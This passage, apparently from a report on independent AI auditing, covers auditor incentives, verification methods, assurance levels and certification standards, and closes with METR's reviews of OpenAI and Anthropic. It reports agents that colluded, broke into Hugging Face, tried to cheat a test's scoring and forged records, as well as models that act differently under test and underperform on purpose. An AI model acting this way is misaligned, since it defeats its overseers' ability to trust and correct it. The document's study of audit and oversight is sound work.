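| Random assignment | $0 | 5% | $250,000 | −$250,000 |
| Orrery chooses and pays, with re-checks | $600,000 | about 20% | about $1 million | about −$400,000 |

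Re-checking one audit in ten would be just enough. But if Calder is a small firm with only $2 million to lose, a false pass remains profitable until the chance of detection reaches 30 per cent. Random assignment also doesn't prevent careless testing, because an auditor with no reason to please Orrery can still save money by doing less work on Lantern. Only the risk of detection discourages that. Researchers tried all three changes together on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

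Harsher penalties for providers are a poor substitute for better incentives for auditors. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection theory to AI models that check other models, cites a result known as the "paradox of penalties". Suppose the provider Orrery saves $2 million by skipping its safety tests and pays $10 million if an inspector catches it. Neither side sees the other's choice in advance. If the inspector checks one time in five, cheating is no better for Orrery than complying. If the government doubles the fine, the inspector checks only one time in ten, and Orrery cheats as often as before.

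How often Orrery cheats depends on the inspector's rewards. If an inspection costs $100,000 and catching Orrery earns the inspector $500,000, inspecting is worthwhile only when Orrery cheats at least one time in five. Doubling the reward would halve that rate. This theory also gives a reason for separation, because a government that cannot commit itself to inspecting can delegate the job to a separately rewarded supervisor, though *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* adds that this creates scope for collusion.

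### Reputation, competition and shopping for a pass

Much of Calder's $5 million penalty is lost future business, so an auditor with a profitable future has more reason to be honest. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models this idea. In each period a new producer offers a product, and buyers learn its quality only after using it. A certifier can measure the quality for a fee and announce it truthfully, or take a bribe and announce the top grade. After one false certificate, buyers never believe that certifier again.

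In an illustrative version of the model, products are worth between $0 and $100, the fee is $25 and measuring costs nothing. Half the producers pay the fee, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per period. The makers of poor products would pay up to $75 for a top grade. If half of that is lost in disguising the bribe, for example as consulting work, the certifier gains $37.50. It stays honest if it values its future business at three periods' profit or more. At a fee of $10, its average profit falls to $8 and the bribe is worth $45, so it must value its future business at nearly six periods' profit to stay honest. If two certifiers shared the work at the $25 fee, each would earn $6.25 per period, and each bribe would be worth six periods' profit.

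Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees and tends towards a natural monopoly. He also suggests that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated accounting from consulting in the US after the Enron scandal, may have increased the threat of capture by reducing the profits a firm would lose by being dishonest. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators do no other significant business with AI companies could have the same effect, although it also removes a convenient way to disguise a bribe.

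The model relies on buyers finding out the true quality. Lantern's users cannot see how it treats other people in distress, and learning from experience whether an AI model can help make a pathogen would be too dangerous. When defects stay hidden, reputation offers little protection, so re-checks matter more.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) is more favourable to competition. In its model, the certifier chooses how much to reveal but does not lie. In a class of cases, a monopolist does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum, while competition can lead to full disclosure. Competition therefore helps when certifiers are reliably truthful, but it can hurt when high profits are what keeps them truthful. The second case looks closer to AI auditing, where the provider usually pays and outsiders would have trouble spotting a false pass.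 *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner) even finds an advantage in revealing less, because imprecise grades limit the bribes a certifier can obtain.

Certifiers who write their own standards can also compete by changing them. In *Competition in Certification Markets*, Fazeli (2019) models two rating agencies and finds that the leader sets a high standard and its rival sets the minimum. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) let sellers choose the test. They find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate and that a social planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard. These results support a public standard-setter more directly than the models of capture do. Auditors who share a common standard cannot lower it to attract clients, though they can still attract them by checking less carefully.

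Shopping for a favourable verdict makes approvals less credible even if every auditor is honest. The strict auditor wrongly passes 20 per cent of non-compliant providers. If a non-compliant provider quietly tries three such auditors, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes it is 49 per cent. If every provider may do this and publish only its best result, confidence that a provider that passed is compliant falls from 92 to about 83 per cent. A public register that lists each audit before it starts would reveal the failed attempts, and assigning auditors at random would prevent providers from shopping for a verdict.

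### When users should trust AI regulation

Several papers use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy more successful players, to study when trust in regulation is justified. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model users who adopt AI or refuse it, providers who comply or cut corners, and regulators who enforce the rules or save the expense. The regulators may be private audit firms to which a government has delegated enforcement.

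In the basic version of the model, a regulator receives funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not it enforces the rules, so it never gains by enforcing them. Regulators stop enforcing, providers stop complying, and users adopt AI only if even an unsafe product benefits them. Heavier fines do not help, because nobody imposes them. Rewards for catching violators help only for a while in some runs. Once providers comply, regulators have nobody to catch, so they relax enforcement and the violations return.

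The outcome improves if users can see each regulator's record and refuse AI that a bad regulator oversees. If all providers comply, a regulator gains by enforcing the rules when its funding, multiplied by the share of users willing to adopt, exceeds the cost of enforcement. Alalawi and colleagues set funding at 4 units. The regulator therefore gains at a cost of 0.5 once more than one user in eight is willing to adopt, but does not gain at a cost of 5 even if every user is willing.

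The model assumes that a regulator's reputation is public before users decide, but people who just want to use a chatbot may not know it. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and commentators could pass the information on. Their regulator both makes and enforces the rules, so the model tests the effect of incentives but not the effect of separating those two roles.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) comes closer to separated roles because it models Clark and Hadfield's market of private regulators. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and companies see its choice before they decide how careful to be. If the government pays regulators only for the violations they catch, the market fails because companies behave well when they face a good regulator. That regulator then earns nothing from its investment, so regulators stop investing.

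What Bova and colleagues call "vigilant" pay works better. Every regulator receives a payment, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed a violation. Investing in good methods is then the better choice if

payment > extra cost of good methods ÷ (1 − d²),

where d is the chance that a careless regulator catches a violation anyway. The square appears because two companies compete under each regulator, which keeps its payment only if it catches both. With an extra cost of 1, the payment must exceed 1 if careless regulators catch nothing, and about 1.33 if they catch half of all violations.

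Bova and colleagues also compare this market with a government that regulates AI companies directly. When the risks are uncertain, the market is better at reducing danger without slowing harmless work. But the government still needs enough expertise to discover what private regulators missed, so delegation reduces its need for expertise less than it might hope.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as checking less often. In their model, users can adopt AI always, never, or depending on what they have seen, and each check has a cost. In the long run, users reject unsafe AI, adopt it widely, or adopt safe AI widely. The safe outcome arises when the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of making it safe and the checking cost is low enough for users to check occasionally. In one set of simulations, the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, but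 providers still made safe AI when the checking cost was low. At a higher checking cost, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at the highest, providers made unsafe AI and users stopped adopting AI.

Bashir and colleagues' model has no auditor, but if users could find and understand a published audit, it could give them an easy way to check providers. A certificate that people trusted completely could instead lead them to stop checking. When nobody checks, providers in the model cut corners unless the penalty alone is enough to deter them.

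## What an auditor can verify about safety, security and ethics

An auditor's error rate depends in practice on what the provider claims and how much it lets the auditor see, although models of certification take that rate as given. Calder can count exactly how many of Orrery's releases the provider tested. But it can only estimate how often Lantern gives the crisis line, and it can't determine by testing whether 98 per cent is often enough.

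### Safety: repeating tests, attacking safeguards and reading records

Suppose Orrery claims that Lantern cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and offers its own test results as evidence. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, sorts what an outsider can do next into three functions. The outsider can check the developer's own assessment ("confirmation"), test the same claim with methods the outsider chooses ("robustness"), or lend the developer expertise or staff for its internal testing ("supplementation").

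The most direct way to confirm a result is to run the test again. Assessors rarely repeat every test, and concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Orrery's limit on hard pathogen questions is 40 per cent, and a score of 38 per cent on 200 questions would be too close to show that the model is below it. A model that could answer 41 per cent of all such questions would score 38 per cent or less about one time in five, so Calder would want a second run with different questions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication often reveals errors in the original test, biased scoring, or results that shift with small changes in wording. But replication may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which developers cannot always share.

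A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. In a methodology review, experts consider whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. In a holistic review, they follow the developer's reasoning from the test results to the decision to release the model. A common flaw is treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Reviewers who work only from documents can miss mistakes in how the developer ran the test. They also learn how the safeguards should work but not how the safeguards perform under attack.

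An outside team can also try to break the safeguards, for instance by wearing them down over a long conversation or by writing chemical names in an unusual notation. One successful attack disproves a claim that the safeguards always hold, but a failed attack proves much less because the result depends on the testers' skill and time. The Forum acknowledges that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release.

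Supplementation can improve a developer's testing, but it isn't an audit, and Calder should not confirm the results of a test that its own biologists helped design. The Forum's report describes the practices of the companies that outsiders would assess, so it is a better guide to testing methods than to how independent the testers should be.

An auditor can often determine more firmly whether Orrery followed its own release procedure, because it can check the records. Calder takes the list of model changes from the system that serves customers, since Orrery's register would omit any release that nobody entered. It matches each change to a test record, checks that the test came before the release, and finds out whether anyone overruled a bad result. It can also compare Orrery's incident log with customer complaints. If 40 customers reported dangerous replies and the log contains 25 of those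 reports, Calder asks what happened to the other 15.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to read release checklists and decision records, and also to interview staff, since practice may differ from policy. Outsiders can also investigate incidents, as METR did in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

### Security: permissions, model weights and penetration tests

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have lost research-related intellectual property to theft, and suspect many more cases. They warn against auditing only the public service, because a provider can protect its customer logins well and still leave its weights or training systems exposed.

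Claims about who has access are among the easiest to check exactly. Suppose Orrery says 12 people can copy Lantern's weights. Calder exports the permissions from the storage system and finds 31 accounts, four of which belong to people who have left the company. Calder then reads the access logs to see whether anyone has used those four accounts. Orrery also claims that an alarm sounds when someone moves a very large file off the network. Calder can test this by moving a dummy file of that size.

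In a penetration test, security experts try to break into a provider's systems with its permission. They look for unexpected routes and often combine several small weaknesses that a checklist would treat separately. For example, an otherwise harmless old test server might hold a password that also opens the storage system. Brundage and colleagues note that testers and companies usually work through the problems together and test again, instead of treating the first attempt as a final pass or fail.

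A successful break-in proves that a provider's model weights aren't secure, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that they are safe from every attacker. If four testers spend three weeks on Orrery's systems and never reach the weights, an ordinary criminal would probably struggle too, but a foreign intelligence service might not. A public standard could therefore specify the attack that a provider must withstand, including the team's skill, its time and whether it starts with an employee's login. An auditor can test that requirement, whereas "the weights must be secure" leaves the auditor to decide how strong an attack to attempt.

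### Ethics: measurable results and contestable thresholds

An auditor can measure bias, privacy and data handling once someone has decided what to measure and how much is acceptable. Suppose Calder repeats its 1,000 crisis conversations in Spanish. Lantern gives the crisis line in 952 of them, compared with 984 in English. The measured gap is 3.2 percentage points, and the true gap is probably between 1.7 and 4.7 points, allowing for chance.

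Whether Calder's data show that Lantern treats Spanish speakers fairly enough depends on the rule applied to them. One possible rule requires the success rate in every language to be at least 80 per cent of the best rate. Lantern passes easily, because its Spanish rate is 97 per cent of its English rate. Another possible rule is that no group may experience failures more than twice as often as any other. Lantern does not meet this rule, because Spanish speakers experience failures three times as often as English speakers.

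Some measures of fairness also conflict with each other. Suppose Lantern flags users who may be at risk of suicide so that a person can review the conversation. In one age group 10 per cent of users are at risk, and in another 5 per cent. In both groups Lantern flags 90 per cent of those at risk and 5 per cent of everyone else, so its error rates are equal. But a flag is correct 67 per cent of the time in the first group and only 49 per cent in the second. Orrery can make the flags equally reliable only by making the error rates unequal, unless Lantern raises no false flags at all.

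Choosing between these measures requires a value judgement about which mistakes matter more and who should bear the consequences. The standard-setter should make this judgement because it can consult the public and answer for its decision. An auditor can help by reporting what each option would cost or which thresholds existing services already meet.

Privacy rules work in the same way. If the standard requires Orrery to delete conversations within 30 days, Calder can open test accounts, mention invented names in conversations, and search the databases, backups and samples of the training data for those names on day 31. Calder can then determine whether Orrery met the deadline, but not whether 30 days was the right one. A shorter period protects users' privacy better, while a longer one gives Orrery more time to investigate abuse.

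A measurable requirement can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites New York City's 2021 law on bias audits of hiring tools, which appears to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

### Levels of access

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had only an ordinary user's access, according to Brundage and colleagues. Through the public interface, Calder can send messages to Lantern and read the replies. These replies are good evidence of what customers receive, but Calder can't tell from them whether a safe reply came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

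A special interface can let the auditor switch off the filters, compare several versions of the model and read the reasoning the model writes before answering. Testing a version without safeguards shows how much harm the model could do if they failed. An auditor with access to the model's internals can examine the weights and the activity inside the model, or train it further to see whether a dangerous ability reappears. This access matters because, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves harmful abilities accessible.

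An auditor can learn things from documents such as incident reports, internal risk assessments and minutes of release meetings that no test of the model can reveal. Records of computing use can also point to models that the provider has not mentioned. If Orrery can account for only 90 per cent of the hours its chips ran, the other 10 per cent may be due to poor bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run.

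An auditor also needs people who can explain the documents. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to staff, and that those who receive a million documents get no more done than those who receive none.

Close contact with staff can, however, weaken evaluators' independence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Chiodo warned that evaluators who have a desk and go to staff drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators might reduce this risk, though each newcomer would need time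 to learn how the company works.

Access is also less useful if the auditor cannot report what it finds. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects that decisions about what to remove will be political and commercial. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could then see what the company had removed. They want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can, if a company refuses access without a good reason.

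### Audits in secure hardware

Deep access creates a risk that the provider's confidential information will leak. The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because if Orrery sees Calder's questions in advance, it can train Lantern to answer them. Companies considering a merger face a similar problem, and often let a small team read confidential files in a controlled environment. AI auditors can likewise work on the provider's premises or on monitored computers.

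A more technical solution is to use a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Orrery would load its encrypted weights into the enclave, and Calder its encrypted questions. The chip would sign a statement identifying the program it was running, so that both could confirm it was the agreed one. The program would then put the questions to the model and release only the agreed results, such as the number of correct answers.

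Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The trial used secure enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips and software from OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. So far, trials have covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Even at full scale, an enclave would solve only part of the problem. Calder would know that the program had tested the file Orrery supplied, but would still need to check that customers receive the same model. Both sides would also have to trust the chip. Calder would still need to interview the engineer who approved the release, because the enclave can only protect tests of the weights.

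### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At a higher level, the auditor takes less on trust, but the provider isn't necessarily safer, since an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
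|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface to several model versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, logs and safety documents, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of test results, basic security failures | Undisclosed models, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
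| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, any process and all relevant staff | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

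The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most for a sceptical reader. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor can find mistakes and negligence but largely assumes the company is not trying to deceive it. Calder's audit of Lantern falls between these two levels, because Calder read a year of release records and interviewed engineers but had no access to the model's internals. If Orrery had kept a second, unregistered model for a large customer, Calder would probably not have found it.

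In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

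The costs are rough guesses, but they suggest that price is not the main obstacle for large companies. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost the same as Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, which is a tiny share of a large developer's revenue. A small company could find it unaffordable. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, which would gain business if companies adopted it. The lists of what each level can miss are still useful, because they show a buyer what a favourable report leaves out.

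### Certified management and tested models

Companies already advertise several certificates and reports that cover quite different aspects of AI. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the arrangements an organisation has for managing its use or development of AI. An auditor can check whether Orrery has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. Orrery could hold the certificate even if Lantern gave the crisis line in only 90 per cent of conversations, as long as Orrery had a working process for finding and dealing with such failures.

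In July 2025, ISO introduced ISO/IEC 42006 for the certification bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). It adds AI-specific rules to an existing standard for certifiers. ISO lists sections on conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, the length of audits, follow-up visits and the withdrawal of certificates. These rules could make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more reliable, but they don't make certification a test of a model.

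SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. Licensed accountants use the SOC 2 criteria to examine an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A SOC 2 report can therefore support Orrery's claims about who can enter its systems, but it provides little evidence about what Lantern tells its users. The AICPA has proposed revising the criteria, and KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

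AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). The security controls involve adversarial tests and safeguards against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads (Cloud Security Alliance). AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between yearly audits.

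| Standard | What the auditor examines | Who writes it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | ISO and IEC | Certification bodies |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification bodies themselves | ISO and IEC | Accreditation bodies |
| SOC 2 | Controls over an organisation's information systems | AICPA | Independent licensed accountants |
| AIUC-1 | Controls around an AI agent, and the agent's behaviour in tests | AIUC | AIUC runs the tests; auditors that it accredits collect the other evidence |

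AIUC also issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, so one company does most of the jobs in the Lantern scheme. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that lenient certification would cost them money, because they would have to pay when a certified agent caused losses. This incentive is real but applies only to harms the policy covers. A court might award damages for a deleted database, but users who get worse answers in Spanish are unlikely to make a claim.

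Outside auditors do part of the assessment for an AIUC-1 certificate. One of them, BSI, is the UK's national standards body and also sells certification. It audits the policies and operational controls. But the provider can choose its auditor, and it chooses which agent to submit. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions, tools and data the audit covered.

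In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai, whose firm, Schellman, was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, considers this a promising combination of established audit practice and technical testing. The pairing fills a gap in SOC 2, but AIUC remains in charge of both the agent standard and the tests.

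### What 1,000 clean trials can prove

Suppose Calder samples 1,000 user requests to Lantern at random and finds no harmful replies. If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. Calder can therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any rate above about 0.3 per cent. It cannot rule out a rate just below that, which would mean nearly 30,000 harmful replies in 10 million requests.

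The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the sample can't establish that. In general, n clean trials rule out rates above about 3/n, so Calder would need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a rate above one in 10,000, and 3 million to rule out one above one in a million.

Calder can learn more by testing the conversations that matter most. If one request in 1,000 concerns suicide, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one, which would reveal almost nothing about how Lantern handles them. If Calder instead drew 1,000 such requests at random and found no failures, it could conclude that the failure rate among them was at most 0.3 per cent. That would mean at most about 30 failures among the 10,000 suicide-related requests in 10 million. In Calder's actual test, 16 of 1,000 conversations went wrong. At that rate, about 160 of the 10,000 would go wrong.

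These figures hold only if the test conversations resemble real ones. Calder's staff may write in complete sentences and state their intentions clearly, while real users hint, misspell and change the subject. The calculation is also not useful for judging resistance to deliberate attacks, because an attacker searches for a message that works rather than picking messages at random. The attacker can then reuse that message and share it. The time skilled testers take to break the safeguards is a better measure of resistance to attack.

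The same arithmetic applies to paper records. If Calder reads 300 randomly chosen incident files out of 20,000 and finds that Orrery handled every one properly, up to 1 per cent of the 20,000, or 200 files, could still contain a mistake.

### Models that change after the audit

Orrery changed Lantern's model nine times in a year, or about once every 40 days. A yearly audit would describe the current model for less than six weeks on average. Even with quarterly tests like AIUC's, the model would change about twice between tests. Smaller changes matter too, since a provider can keep the same model but loosen a filter, add a memory or give the model access to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

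They propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it remains valid and lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the live service automatically. For Lantern, a program could send a few hundred test messages a day and alert Calder if the answers changed. A public list of approved services would also need to show when an approval had lapsed, or customers would keep relying on it.

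An audit can also cover the wrong model from the start. Developers usually have many versions, including experimental models, special versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A sound audit of the best-known version provides little evidence about the others. At AAL-2 and above, auditors are supposed to confirm that the model they tested matches the one in use, for instance by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers.

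### Models that behave differently in tests

A larger sample doesn't help if a model behaves differently when a conversation looks like a test. Krywko reports that in August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

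Lantern's rate was 98.4 per cent in Calder's test conversations but might, for example, be only 95 per cent in real ones. Holding 100,000 test conversations instead of 1,000 would give Calder a more precise estimate of the test rate but would not reveal this difference. To measure it, Calder would have to compare the test results with a sample of real conversations, with suitable protection for users' privacy.

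Chiodo favours this kind of sampling because he thinks test environments can't be trusted on their own. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that it doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. For a crisis line, Calder could accept some delay and use both methods. For pathogens, the delay would be too dangerous, so auditors still depend on tests that might be misleading for the most severe risks.

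Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to. Steinhardt says this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. A suspicious passage is still evidence, but the absence of one is less reassuring than it was, so access to written reasoning, which is part of AAL-1, has become less valuable. Examining the model's internals may help, and at AAL-2 auditors are meant to use them to look for deliberate underperformance.

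### Requirements without a threshold

Often nobody has decided what result counts as a pass. The Journal of Accountancy observed in November 2025 that choosing which criteria to measure can be hard without a comprehensive framework, and that the vendor must consider its own risks before the examination begins. The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards for testing frontier models makes assessments hard to compare. If one auditor reports a 2 per cent failure rate on easy questions and another reports 5 per cent on hard ones, a buyer cannot tell which service is safer.

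A standard may also require a safeguard without stating how well it has to work. The AIUC-1 controls listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* include internal testing before deployment and safeguards against harmful outputs such as high-risk advice. Against such a standard, an auditor can confirm that Orrery has a filter for dangerous advice, but not whether stopping 70 per cent of it is good enough. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls, and suggests that buyers ask what testing lies behind them.

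Some laws set no requirements for certain risks. Brundage and colleagues compared laws and company policies with their own list of risks. They found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover a group of harms that includes emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm, and that the EU's code of practice and company policies cover it only partly. An auditor who checked Orrery against either state law alone would have no reason to test whether Lantern refers suicidal users to a crisis line.

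## Case reports: what outside reviewers of AI developers have found

Outsiders were reviewing the leading AI developers before any law required it. The developer usually invites them, and they have no public standard to apply. Their reports are still the best available record of what an auditor with good access can find. Many of the most detailed come from METR, the non-profit that now has staff working inside Anthropic.

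### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

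METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The reviewers also questioned nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

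OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. When the reviewers noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set. To check that set, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had refused the later visits, METR would have had less than a quarter of the transcripts.

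The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records that agents had deliberately created, although the ones the reviewers spotted were small, obvious experiments. This is a problem for auditors such as Calder, which assumed when it read Orrery's release records that the software under audit had not tampered with them.

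Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR reports that its analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied. Another company's model might have been less compromised, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product process its confidential transcripts.

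METR had no standard to apply. It agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, six of which resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour. The seven questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone or whether the planned repairs were adequate. A customer deciding whether to rely on OpenAI would probably care most about these three points.

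OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. It also cut some details of how it trained the main model. METR states that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. But METR didn't see that document before publication and had no mandate to assess the repairs, so METR's report isn't evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem.

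### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports assessing how much risk its models pose, and METR has reviewed several of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, for example by speeding up AI development beyond anyone's control. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its employees.

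METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey could not support the claim. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "less than 50 per cent", so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent and one who put it at 0.1 per cent would have given the same answer. Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic's correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50 per cent and one missing.

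METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An auditor would have failed this part of Anthropic's report under a rule that the developer must give adequate evidence for its conclusion, but passed it under a rule that the risk must be very low. METR had neither rule. It used its own criteria to grade the main claims, which were the quality of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed.

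Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, and it removed nothing. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the survey result. The correction is a small but concrete change that an outsider brought about. METR also recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and finer-grained answer options.

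METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with very different levels of access and effort. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could again veto publication. The other review, on automated research, was part of a much larger project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and put in as much work as two or three full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR again took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

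With this access, METR could compare Anthropic's public and private reports. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may well have been true, but it was more confident than the private one, and only someone with access to both could have known that.

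In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold finding is the closest of METR's findings to an audit result because it compares models with a written limit, although Anthropic wrote that limit.

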